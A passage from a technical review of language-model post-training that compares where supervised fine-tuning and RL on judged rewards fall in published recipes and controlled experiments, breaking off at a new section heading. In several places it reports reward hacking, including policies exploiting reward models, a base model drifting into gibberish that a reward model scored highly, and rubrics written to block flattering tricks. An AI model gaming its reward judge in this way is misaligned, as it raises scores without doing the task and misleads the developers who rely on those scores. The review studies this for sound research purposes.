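The equivalences so far turn RL into maximum likelihood. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from SFT and proves that it is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward under which the demonstrations would be the best behavior. The proof treats each token as an action, weights all tokens equally, and puts no extra penalty on the form of the reward. Under these conditions, the SFT loss is equivalent to the objective of the existing method inverse soft-Q learning, and the network's scores for possible next tokens are a soft Q-function.

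One can then read a reward for each token from the SFT model:

$$\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $V$ is the value of a partial text. When the rewards are summed over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel. The total reward that SFT learns is therefore $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, the log-probability that the SFT model gives to the answer, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

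By the last step of the theorem above, running RL with an entropy bonus on exactly this reward would return the SFT policy. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT from the reward. This change favors tokens that became more likely in the second half of SFT. The resulting policies beat their SFT starting points for four pretrained models.

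A further theorem bounds the error in the learned reward by the error in the policy, but it requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, which the equivalence with SFT doesn't provide. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that every SFT model contains a reliable judge. Demonstrations include no rejected answers, so the implied reward for a bad reply unlike any demonstration depends on how the network extrapolates.

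## Where do published recipes put each stage?

Most developers run SFT before RL on a judged score. This order roughly matches the theory's recommendation, but developers adopted it several years before the theory appeared.

Published recipes show the order of stages a laboratory chose, but they seldom show that this order beats another. Testing that would mean training a large model again with the stages rearranged, and few developers report doing so. Technical reports more often compare a model before and after a stage, which measures what the stage added at that point in training, with the data used.

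### Demonstrations, then a reward model, then RL

OpenAI set the pattern in 2020 with its work on summarizing forum posts. It ran SFT on posts with human-written summaries, asked people to compare pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on their choices, and then ran RL against that reward model. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger trained only with SFT.

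InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022, applied the same three steps to general instructions. It used about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL, according to Lambert. Raters preferred the RL models to SFT models of the same size. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version, which mixed some pretraining text into the RL updates, to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

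In both projects, the only RL stage used a judged reward, and human raters clearly preferred the RL models to the SFT models. But the RL models had also learned from tens of thousands of comparisons that the SFT models never saw. The results therefore show that comparisons plus RL are worth adding to demonstrations. They don't show how well RL would have worked without the demonstrations, or how much it would have helped to spend the same money on more demonstrations.

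SFT shaped the judge as well as the policy, because InstructGPT's reward model also started from the SFT checkpoint.

Meta soon turned the sequence into a loop. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) reports that each later round of Llama 2 training (2023) used rejection sampling and then RL, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 (2024) went through six rounds of rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. It used no online RL, and its reward model only filtered samples. "SFT before RL" describes little more than the first round of a loop like this.

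### Two recipes for safe conduct

Safe conduct has no answer key either, and people disagree about where the line should run. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels for harm. Short written principles, 16 for revising replies and 16 for comparing them, took the labels' place. The recipe runs as follows:

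1. A model that RL has already made helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Asked how to get into a neighbor's wifi, it names an app.
2. The same model criticizes its reply in the light of a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt.
3. SFT trains a pretrained model on the revisions for about 183,000 prompts, together with ordinary helpful replies.
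4. The SFT model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model picks the better one according to a principle.
5. A reward model learns from these choices and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness.
6. RL trains the SFT model against this reward model.

The last step is RL with judged rewards, but RL also comes first, because the demonstrations come from a model already trained with it. Bai and colleagues explain that the supervised stage is meant to shift the model's replies before RL, so that RL needs less exploration and less total training.

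Crowdworkers found the final model much more harmless than the model after SFT alone. The SFT model was more harmless but less helpful than a model trained by RL for helpfulness only.

The study has no run that keeps the same reward model but skips the supervised stage. It includes models that went straight from pretraining to RL on human comparisons, and the constitutional model beat them on harmlessness. But those models had a different starting point and different labels, so the gain can't be credited to SFT. Raters were also instructed to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, which favored the constitutional model because the other models were trained on comparisons from a period when evasive replies had often won.

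One remark in the paper counts against starting with supervised training. In earlier work, the team had begun RL from a model trained to imitate its own behavior under a helpful prompt, but they dropped that step because RL improved the model so much more. That work concerned helpfulness, where a pretrained model presumably produces some decent answers to reinforce, whereas polite, reasoned refusals may be rarer.

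Too much RL in the judged stage made the model overly harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, and so did softer labels. When the judging model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were always close to 0% or 100%, and limiting them to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

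This recipe uses the principles to produce revisions and labels, without including them in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) trains the model on the rules themselves. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained for helpfulness without safety data. It adds the relevant safety policy to each prompt, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and filters them with a reward model that is also given the policy. It then removes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on the filtered examples, so the model must recall the policy as it reasons. Finally, it runs RL with the same reward model, again given the policy, as the judge.

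Because the judge is used in both stages, a mistake in how it interprets the policy would affect the demonstrations and the RL scores, and nothing in the second stage would correct it.

OpenAI reports that o1, trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time while refusing fewer harmless requests. Those models differ from o1 in much more than their safety training, so this is weak evidence about what each stage contributes. In the full paper, Guan and colleagues run a more useful test in a smaller training setup, with safety data in neither stage, SFT only, RL only, or both. Including it in both stages worked best for withholding disallowed content and following the style rules, while including it in only one gave results between those for both and neither. The effects on jailbreaks and needless refusals were less clear.

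This is the closest either safety recipe comes to a test of the combination. But the model with safety data in both stages also had more safety training overall, and nobody tried the stages in reverse order.

Both companies have since changed their training goals more than the order of their training stages. In 2024, Anthropic adapted the AI-feedback half of its method to give Claude 3 a character, having the model rank its own replies by how well they fit a list of traits. For GPT-5, OpenAI kept SFT followed by RL but trained the model to help as far as it safely can, rather than choose between complying and refusing.

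### Verifiable rewards first, judged rewards last

Once RL on verifiable rewards became common, developers had to decide whether to use judged rewards before or after it. Tülu 3 (2024), an openly documented recipe, used them first. Lambert describes its three stages: SFT on about a million examples, preference training on about a million pairs, and a small RL stage on roughly 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards.

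DeepSeek-R1 (2025) put them at the end. DeepSeek first trained a separate model, R1-Zero, by RL alone from the base model. Lambert then lists four stages for R1 itself:

1. SFT on heavily filtered reasoning samples from R1-Zero.
2. RL on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, until scores stop improving.
3. Rejection sampling from the RL checkpoint, followed by SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some three quarters are reasoning problems and the rest general requests.
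4. RL on a mixture of reasoning problems with verifiable rewards and general requests with preference reward models.

The third stage uses SFT for a different purpose than InstructGPT did. It trains the model on samples produced after RL, with the unwanted ones removed, and on general tasks that RL has not yet covered. The resulting model is the starting point for the only stage with judged rewards.

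Accounts of R1 sometimes leave that last stage out. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, for example, says that DeepSeek avoided model-based evaluation at every stage for fear of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task). That is true of R1-Zero, but R1 was trained with preference rewards in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. DeepSeek limited them to those steps because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

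DeepSeek also published scores for the checkpoints between stages. The final stage raised R1's score by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks on which a language model compares answers. Scores in mathematics and coding changed little. A short judged stage at the end can apparently improve a model's conversation a great deal, at least as another model judges it. It is unknown whether that stage would have raised the chat scores as much if it had come before the reasoning stage.

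It is reasonable to optimize a judged reward last, when the policy is otherwise finished, because such a reward is safe to optimize only for a limited time and later training could undo the result. But Tülu 3 successfully used the opposite order, with far less RL, and the two recipes differ in too many ways for their results to show which order is better.

### When the policy's own checkpoint becomes the judge

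Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, uses judged rewards during RL rather than keeping them for a final stage. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, Moonshot first included preference data in fine-tuning so that the model would be a competent judge. During RL, one copy of the model writes answers and another compares them in pairs against three rubrics. A core rubric covers clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. A prescriptive rubric forbids known tricks, such as opening with a compliment or explaining why the answer is good. The third rubric, which people wrote for particular contexts, is unpublished.

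Moonshot also trains the model on verifiable tasks and updates the judge throughout, hoping that what the model learns from checkable problems will make it a better judge of uncheckable ones. Updating the judge is appealing because a fixed one falls behind as the policy improves. But a policy and a judge that share weights may also miss the same errors, and Moonshot reports no comparison with a separate judge.

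The model did well on creative writing and emotional intelligence benchmarks. It also picked up a bias from the rubrics, which discourage hedging and self-qualification. Moonshot acknowledges that this makes the model sound confident even when the question is ambiguous.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer StepFun, separates the two kinds of reward more strictly. For logic, code and instruction following, programs check the answers. For science and mathematics problems, a model checks them. Using a model did 2% better on average than using a simple mathematical checker over 450 training steps. For open-ended requests, a generative reward model (one that reasons in text before giving a verdict) compares each answer with a fixed reference answer and estimates the probability that the new answer is better. The reward is that probability minus a penalty for length. Answers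 with invented citations or overconfident claims get zero.

For research reports, the judge uses a rubric instead, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun found that "partially satisfied" marks often differed from experts' judgments, so it converted all marks to yes or no before training.

StepFun computes the scores separately but does not give judged rewards a stage of their own. Its recipe starts with SFT, then uses RL to train specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and human preference. A fresh model then goes through SFT on the specialists' filtered answers, followed by a final round of RL. Both RL stages use judged rewards.

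StepFun also builds its generative reward model from the SFT checkpoint, as OpenAI did with its reward model in 2022. StepFun added a second model that lowers the reward model's training reward when the reward model reaches the right preference through faulty reasoning. This raised scores on every benchmark by between 0.5% and 3% in a test of 200 RL steps. The report's ablations of this kind test rewards and the RL algorithm, but not the order of the stages.

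### Training specialists and merging them

RL has grown from a small final step into the largest part of some training runs. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek-R1, and over 1.7 times as many for Beam, a 2026 model from Reflection. As RL grew, many laboratories split it up, training several specialist models separately and combining them into one at the end.

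The usual way to combine specialist models is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities of whichever specialist covers the task. Lambert and Timbers trace the method to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026 and report that DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten teachers. They give three reasons for its spread: training on mathematics, code and agent tasks in one RL run eventually improves some at the expense of others; separate teams can train specialists in parallel; and distillation techniques had become good enough.

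*MOPD* (2026) adds that a failed run or a changed setting for one teacher doesn't affect the others. These are good reasons, but several are about running a large organization, so a laboratory might well adopt the method even if one long RL run would produce an equally good model.

The recipes share an outline but differ in most details. In *MOPD*, the student starts from the same SFT checkpoint as its teachers, which keeps their answers similar. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds a general RL stage with verifiable rewards after SFT, then trains twelve specialists with further SFT and RL. *Motif 3* (2026) trains six teachers with GRPO and a seventh, for software engineering, with SFT alone. *InfiX-V1* (2026) merges several SFT models to make the student, which then learns from the RL specialists.

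Other laboratories kept the stages in sequence. GLM-5 went through SFT, then RL for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, in that order. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft trained three specialists with RL, combined them by SFT on their outputs, and finished with more RL. In *Q&A 3*, an undated lecture, Lambert describes the industry's practice as forking and merging with some sequence too, which matches the recipes in the table.

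| Recipe | Order of stages | Where judged rewards enter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarization (2020), InstructGPT (2022) | SFT → reward model → RL | The only RL stage |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | SFT on self-revised answers → reward model → RL | RL, mostly from AI choices for harm and human ones for helpfulness |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of rejection sampling → SFT → DPO | Every round |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT → preference training → RL | Preference training, before verifiable RL |
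| Deliberative alignment (2024) | SFT on reasoning that cites the policy → RL | Filtering the demonstrations, then RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT → RL → SFT on filtered samples → RL | Late in the final RL stage |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | SFT → RL | Throughout RL, alongside verifiable rewards |
| Step 3.5 Flash (2026) | SFT → specialist RL → SFT on specialists' answers → RL | Some specialists, and the final RL stage |
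| Solar Open 2 (2026) | SFT → RL → specialists (SFT, RL) → distillation | Not in the first RL stage, which is verifiable |
| Beam (2026) | Two teachers (each SFT → RL) → distillation | Both teachers |

When distillation comes last, the final stage has no reward of its own, so a judge can affect the finished model only through a teacher. Before distilling a teacher trained on judged rewards into the student, developers can examine it and retrain it if it has learned to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers.

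### How Beam's supervised stage affected its judged RL

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has the most direct evidence on how SFT and judged RL interact in a large recipe. Reflection trained two teachers from one checkpoint. The agentic teacher learned coding, science and office work, and the alignment teacher learned safety, accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Each had its own SFT and RL stages, but the agentic teacher also trained on 58% of the alignment teacher's demonstrations. This overlap made the final merge converge faster.

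Both teachers received rewards from judges. For reports, spreadsheets and presentations, a judge with tools opened the files the agentic teacher produced, checked the calculations and applied a weighted rubric. A deliverable that scored above a threshold earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0. Reflection looked for flawed tasks beforehand by having one judge apply the rubric and another assess whether the work achieved its purpose, then finding cases where the two disagreed.

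A generative reward model judged helpfulness by comparing the alignment teacher's answers with a fixed answer from another model. Reflection measured progress by Elo score in a simulated contest, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In the first version of the recipe, the score peaked early and collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model, and in the second it leveled off early. After Reflection strengthened the judges, replaced the comparison answers and fixed the exploits, the score rose throughout training.

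A language model judges the contest, so the rise alone might mean little. Reflection also collected fresh human ratings every two weeks. Human raters preferred Beam to a rival model, GLM-5.2, 56.3% of the time, close to the 56.5% predicted from the contest results.

Reflection put a few demonstrations of each desired behavior into SFT before rewarding that behavior in RL. For example, the starting policy rarely admitted ignorance, which left RL with almost nothing to reinforce. Reflection therefore built a small SFT set from an earlier checkpoint's own answers, about two thirds of them admissions of ignorance on questions it tended to get wrong. The RL reward was then 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer.

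Before RL, the model gave wrong answers when reasoning at length to 41% of the test questions on which it abstained after brief reasoning. After RL, it did so for 12%. A judge scored the answers by comparing them with known ones, so these scores are much closer to a verifiable reward than the helpfulness scores are.

In Reflection's helpfulness training, successive versions of the SFT data raised the Elo score at the start of RL by about 100 points. Reflection also rewrote the reasoning in its conversational demonstrations to be shorter and less formulaic. This didn't change the starting score, but the score then rose much faster under an identical RL recipe. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment on judged rewards, and it means that a developer can't choose the best SFT checkpoint for RL by answer quality alone.

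The report doesn't explain the faster rise. Less formulaic reasoning may have led to more varied answers, which would give GRPO larger differences to learn from.

Reflection went on to predict what RL would do to a given habit, such as using unnecessary formatting. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that show the habit, and $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Let $g$ be the reward advantage of rollouts with the habit over those without it, in units of the standard deviation within a group. Then

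$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where $t$ is training time and $c$ is a constant of the training setup. If SFT raises a useful habit from 1% of rollouts to 10%, the product $p(1-p)$ goes from about 0.01 to 0.09, and RL initially strengthens the habit nine times as fast. If the judge is indifferent to the habit, $g$ is zero and its frequency stays where SFT left it. Demonstrations thus settle whatever the judge doesn't care about.

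Reflection used a companion equation for the reward itself, fitting its constant on one run. Across 318 runs, the equation's predictions of the gains in individual reward components had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A simpler predictor, the reward of the best of several samples from the starting policy, reached 0.46. The components included both verifiable and judged rewards, and all the runs came from one laboratory.

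Reflection measured $p$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before RL began, and used the resulting forecasts to decide which filters and penalties to add. The method should work well for habits already visible by then. It can't forecast an exploit the policy hasn't found yet, because nobody can measure the reward for an answer that isn't in the sample.

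## Does supervised fine-tuning help before RL on a judge's score?

A light supervised stage seems to help before RL on a judge's score, but few experiments test this directly. The cleanest ones start from models that had already been through SFT, so they provide little evidence about skipping it altogether.

A decisive experiment would run the same RL on a pretrained model with and without SFT first, repeat each run several times, and have people grade the answers blind. None of the studies below does all of this. Experiments that test SFT before RL more often use verifiable rewards than a judge's score.

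### A warm start for medical dialogue

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InfiMed-ORBIT*, come closest to answering this question. They used GRPO, with groups of eight replies, to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model from Alibaba, to reply in medical consultations. Their RL data were 2,082 consultations with about 12 criteria each. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the criteria, using physicians' criteria for similar HealthBench cases as examples, and a larger Qwen model judged the replies.

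For the warm start, they collected answers to the same consultations from Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters. They ran SFT on these answers at three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters), then trained every version with RL for 500 steps. GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench cases. The model they trained scored 7.2 before this training.

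| Supervised stage before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2 |
| SFT at learning rate 10⁻⁷ | 25.2 |
| SFT at learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 23.1 |
| SFT at learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 20.3 |

RL alone raised the score by 13 points, and the best warm start added a useful 5 more. In another experiment, increasing the number of RL consultations from 2,000 to 8,000 raised the score from 20.2 to 25.9, so 2,000 demonstrations helped about as much as 6,000 more consultations with rubrics.

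The heaviest SFT brought no benefit. Wang and colleagues show why with a patient whose symptoms suggest bleeding in the upper gut. After the lightest SFT, the model wrote a short answer that named the main risk and two possible diagnoses. After the heaviest, at 10⁻⁵, it wrote 450 tokens of boilerplate in the teacher's style and ignored the details of the case. More than 72% of its rollouts during RL followed the same template. Near-identical replies get near-identical scores, and the training code discards groups whose scores don't vary, so GRPO had little left to train on.

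This suggests that a warm start should move the policy toward good answers but leave its answers varied. The best SFT stage was very light. With about 1,900 training examples in batches of 64, two to four passes over the data make roughly 60 to 120 updates. The usual optimizer moves a parameter by about the learning rate per update, so SFT at 10⁻⁷ could have moved the parameters at most 2–3% as far as 500 steps of RL at 10⁻⁶. A 5-point gain from such a small change is a little surprising. Perhaps a small change is enough to shift a model's style of answering, or perhaps some of the gain was luck.

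With one run per setting, we can't tell how much the scores would vary if the models were trained again. Wang and colleagues graded one trained model three times and found a standard deviation of only 0.42 points, but that measures only the grader's consistency. The choice of test cases also makes a difference between two models on 1,000 cases uncertain by very roughly 2.6 points either way, judging by the interval they report for a comparison on 200 cases. The 5-point gain is larger than that, but the gap between the two lighter learning rates is not. The training budgets may also differ, since elsewhere the paper gives 320 steps for what looks like the same 20.2 run.

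Results from a single small model also can't show whether the demonstrations prepared the policy for RL or only taught it medicine. Baichuan-M2 has eight times as many parameters and scored 34.5 on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the grader. A model already as good as its teacher might gain nothing from copying it. The SFT checkpoints' scores before RL would help, but the comparison of learning rates gives only the final scores. In a separate test on 200 cases, also graded by GPT-4.1, SFT alone gained 6.3 points over the original model and RL alone gained 11.1, though the difference between these gains could be due to chance.

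The evaluation resembles the training reward because the training rubrics imitate HealthBench rubrics. However, none of the hard cases went into the training rubrics, and the training judge and the grader come from different model families. Wang and colleagues describe the result as generalization to new prompts within a common rubric framework. The similarity between the rubrics probably inflates the 13-point gain from RL more than the 5-point gain from the warm start, because all four runs trained on the same rubrics.

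On the 200 cases, RL alone also lowered the score for communication quality from 53.8 to 45.6, as replies grew longer and more defensive. SFT alone avoided this drop, so a warm start might prevent it during RL, but the paper doesn't report scores by category for the warm-started runs.

### An extra supervised stage, or none at all

Wang and colleagues label this comparison "SFT+RL vs Zero-RL", where "Zero" means no *additional* SFT before RL. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through its developer's own SFT, so the experiment tests whether 2,000 more demonstrations help a model that can already hold a conversation.

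It is easy to miss that a starting model has already been fine-tuned, partly because of how developers name their models. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, "Qwen2.5-7B" is the pretrained model, and the fine-tuned version adds "Instruct" to the name. In the Qwen3 series, "Qwen3-8B" is the fine-tuned model, and the pretrained version adds "Base". A paper that runs RL "directly from Qwen3-8B" is therefore testing whether an already fine-tuned model needs another supervised stage.

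If RL does well without an extra SFT stage, the developer's SFT may already have taught the model everything it needs for RL, such as answering the question and stopping when the answer is complete. If an extra stage hurts performance, it may have overwritten good general training with something narrower. Neither result shows how well RL would work on a model with no SFT.

*DR Tulu* (2025) also starts from a model that had already been through its developer's SFT, Qwen3-8B. It trains the model to do deep research, which means gathering sources and writing a long report, using rubrics that change during training. RL directly from Qwen3-8B improved the scores dramatically, but in runs of up to 4,000 steps it still did worse than RL after SFT on just 5% of the available demonstrations. Both did better than RL with random rewards, a sensible control because some Qwen models improve even when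 the reward is meaningless. The result agrees with the medical one, on a larger model and a quite different task.

*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu et al., 2026) trains fine-tuned Qwen3 models to write. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) trains Command R7B, a chat model from Cohere, to follow detailed instructions. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang et al., 2025) runs RL on a model that has had no SFT, as do Gunjal et al.

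| Study | RL starts from | Judge in training | Evaluation | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct (fine-tuned) | Qwen3-30B with generated rubrics | HealthBench-Hard, GPT-OSS-120B | RL with and without extra SFT |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B (fine-tuned), after more SFT | Qwen3-32B with generated rubrics | WritingBench, its own 7B critic | SFT, and SFT then RL |
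| Dash and colleagues | Command R7B (fine-tuned), after more SFT | GPT-OSS-20B with generated checklists | IFEval, checked by rules | SFT or RL |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-32B-Base (pretrained only), or an in-house SFT model | Their own pairwise judge, or a reward model | A separate reward model, and WritingBench | SFT, RL, and SFT then RL |
| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | HealthBench subset, GPT-4o-mini | SFT or RL |

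Using the same judge to provide the RL reward and to compare RL with SFT favors RL, since only RL trains on that judge's scores. The policy can over-optimize, raising its scores without a matching improvement in quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found this in policies trained against judges that don't reason before scoring, when a stronger judge graded them.

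### Starting from a true base model

Among the studies in the table that combine SFT and RL, only the one by Jia and colleagues also starts RL from a pretrained model without SFT. The task is mostly Chinese creative and everyday writing. Their judge reads two texts, writes principles and a critique, and gives each a score from 0 to 10. At each step, the policy writes a group of texts, the training code picks one at random as a reference, and the judge compares the others with it. A text earns +1 if it beats the reference and −1 if it doesn't. For comparison, they also train against an ordinary reward model with GRPO.

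They grade the results on 211 requests with a separate reward model, which they trained on human comparisons of earlier answers to those requests:

| Starting model | No RL | RL on the reward model | RL on the pairwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 1.23 | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| In-house SFT model | 3.31 | 3.69 | 3.93 |

After RL with the pairwise judge, the base model scored higher than the SFT model had before RL, without seeing any demonstrations. Starting RL from the SFT model instead of the base model raised the final score by only 0.09 with the pairwise judge, but by 0.86 with the ordinary reward model.

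The difference probably comes from reward hacking. Early in training against the reward model, the base model's texts turned into gibberish. A fine-tuned policy seldom writes gibberish, so RL has few chances to reinforce it, even if the reward model would score it highly. If this is right, fine-tuning first helps most when the reward is easy to exploit and little when it is robust. This would be useful to know, because developers often can't tell in advance how robust their judge is.

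The comparison isn't controlled enough to establish this, though. Jia and colleagues don't describe the data behind their in-house SFT model, which they had already trained to reason and follow instructions, so the two rows may differ in much more than supervised training on writing. The last two columns also differ in both the RL algorithm and the judge. The grader is a different model from both training judges, but it was trained on the same company's human preference data, so it may have some of the same biases.

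Their second benchmark, WritingBench, which covers 100 kinds of writing task, is hard to trust because the model that wrote gibberish got the highest score, 8.87. With the pairwise judge, the model that started from SFT scored 8.68 and the one that skipped SFT scored 8.29, a larger lead than on the first benchmark. Human raters compared the SFT model before and after RL with the pairwise judge. They preferred the RL version in 47 cases and the original in 13, with 106 ties. They didn't compare the RL version with the model that skipped SFT, which would have been the most useful comparison.

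Gunjal and colleagues also started from a base model. In one set of experiments, they trained it on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 20.4% after SFT on expert answers. After RL, it scored 23.9% when the judge gave a simple overall rating, 31.7% when the judge compared replies with the expert answers, and 35.9% when the judge used rubrics that a model had drafted from those answers. Using the expert answers to guide the judge therefore led to much higher scores than training the model to imitate them.

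This is the comparison most favorable to RL. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the test answers, and the prompts for both came from the same benchmark, although physicians had written the test rubrics. The comparison does show that a base model can begin RL on judged medical answers without demonstrations. But the study didn't include RL on the SFT model, so it doesn't show whether the expert answers would have been good preparation for RL. They could have been, even though the SFT model scored poorly, because the Beam results showed that two SFT checkpoints with the same score can improve at very different rates under RL.

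A base model needs some way to produce answers in a form that can be scored. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) trains models to write out their thoughts before a chat reply, which the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B don't do by themselves. One version of the method teaches this format by SFT on Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to 6,000 prompts. The other asks for the format in the prompt and goes straight to RL. If a prompt is enough to produce the format, a supervised stage is justified only by what the demonstrations teach beyond it.

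### What RL adds to SFT in writing

*Writer-R1* runs RL only after SFT, so its results can show what RL adds to SFT but not whether RL works better with SFT first.

Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write a rubric for each of 19,000 writing requests. In their preferred method, the model proposes 15 to 20 qualities that matter for the request, merges them into 5 to 8, then describes weak and strong performance on each. A simpler method asks for the whole rubric at once. For 15,000 of the requests, Qwen3-32B also wrote five answers, and the one that scored best under the rubric became the demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. They used the remaining 4,000 or so requests for RL. The policy sees both the request and its rubric during and after training.

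Qwen3-4B scored 0.681 on WritingBench before this training. The results afterwards were:

| Rubric | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.725 | not run |
| Written all at once | 0.719 | 0.766 |
| Built in three steps | 0.816 | 0.863 |

RL added 0.047 in both cases, although one SFT model started almost 0.1 ahead of the other. The better start therefore didn't reduce the gain from RL, at least at these levels. However, the rubrics behind the RL rewards also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point. With the simpler rubrics, RL lowered the score for academic and engineering writing from 0.78 to 0.74, even though the overall score rose.

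Some of the increase from 0.725 to 0.816 may come from rubrics supplied at test time rather than from SFT on better demonstrations. A second small model writes a rubric for every request, so the model writing the answer in effect receives a description of what a good answer contains. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its answers using rubrics from that same small model, its score rose from 0.796 to 0.864 without any training. Testing the original Qwen3-4B with the rubrics would have separated their effect from that of SFT.

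WritingBench uses its own criteria and critic, so it is fairly independent of the training judge. But it rewarded gibberish in Jia and colleagues' experiments, so it is reassuring that human ratings also rose. Four experts who didn't know which model wrote each response rated the 4-billion-parameter model 0.546 before training and 0.708 after the full pipeline. They didn't rate the model between SFT and RL, so their scores don't show how much each stage contributed.

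### SFT against RL

Several studies compare supervised fine-tuning and RL as alternatives. They help developers who can use only one, and they show how a supervised stage can go wrong before RL begins.

*Soft-SVeRL* is the most informative paper here because it trains on judged rewards but tests against ground truth. Its prompts contain requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. Dash and colleagues use such a program only for evaluation and for one reference run with a verifiable reward. In the main runs, DeepSeek-R1 turns each prompt into a checklist, GPT-OSS-20B marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the share marked as met. In another variant, the policy judges its own responses, and labeled examples help keep its judgments accurate.

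For the supervised alternative, they trained the same model on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, which is about six times as large as the judge. Both alternatives started from a version of Command R7B that had already received additional SFT on mathematics and code.

| Training | IFEval (instructions) | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| SFT on answers from the 120B model | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
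| RL with the 20B judge | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| RL with rule-based rewards | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |

SFT improved instruction following almost four fifths as much as RL with a judge did, but it lowered the score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 4.0 points, while RL raised it by 2.0. Neither method trained on any mathematics. The AIME result shows the same pattern but is based on very few problems. SFT with a lower learning rate might have caused less forgetting, as the medical experiment suggests.

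A program scored the test, so the RL model's lead can't come from having learned what the judge scores highly. This makes the result more trustworthy than those from medicine and writing, but it may not fully carry over to those fields, because checking a text for a forbidden word is much easier than deciding whether a poem works. The judge also has to be good enough. When the untrained policy served as the judge and nothing stabilized it, the IFEval score was still 73.8 after 200 steps of RL.

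Dash and colleagues never run RL after their SFT stage. If they had, RL would have started about 8 points higher on instructions and 4 points lower in mathematics, and the study doesn't show whether RL would have recovered the loss in mathematics.

Supervised training can do far more damage than this. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) ran SFT on answers without written-out reasoning. The score on HealthBench-Hard fell from 0.1988 to 0.0004, with Kimi K2 as the grader and the model answering without reasoning both times. RL in the same study reached 0.446. The SFT model was the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, which is the one a developer would normally pick. That loss measures how well the model predicts the demonstrations' tokens, and it is evidently a poor measure of the quality of the model's own answers.

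*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses a learned reward that comes from a language model's internal features rather than a judge's written opinion. It describes an abandoned plan to run SFT on example corrections and start RL from the result if SFT helped a little. SFT didn't help enough, and collecting as many demonstrations as RL had rollouts would have cost far too much. In a later attempt with more varied examples, SFT beat the original model by 8 percentage points but trailed RL by more than 15. This SFT result comes from a single run, and a higher learning rate had produced gibberish.

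In these studies, the RL runs also used much more computation and learned from many more answers than SFT did, or were trained with a judge that was also used in the test. RL consistently beat SFT, but the size of its lead depended heavily on how much effort went into SFT.

### The judge may need a warm start too

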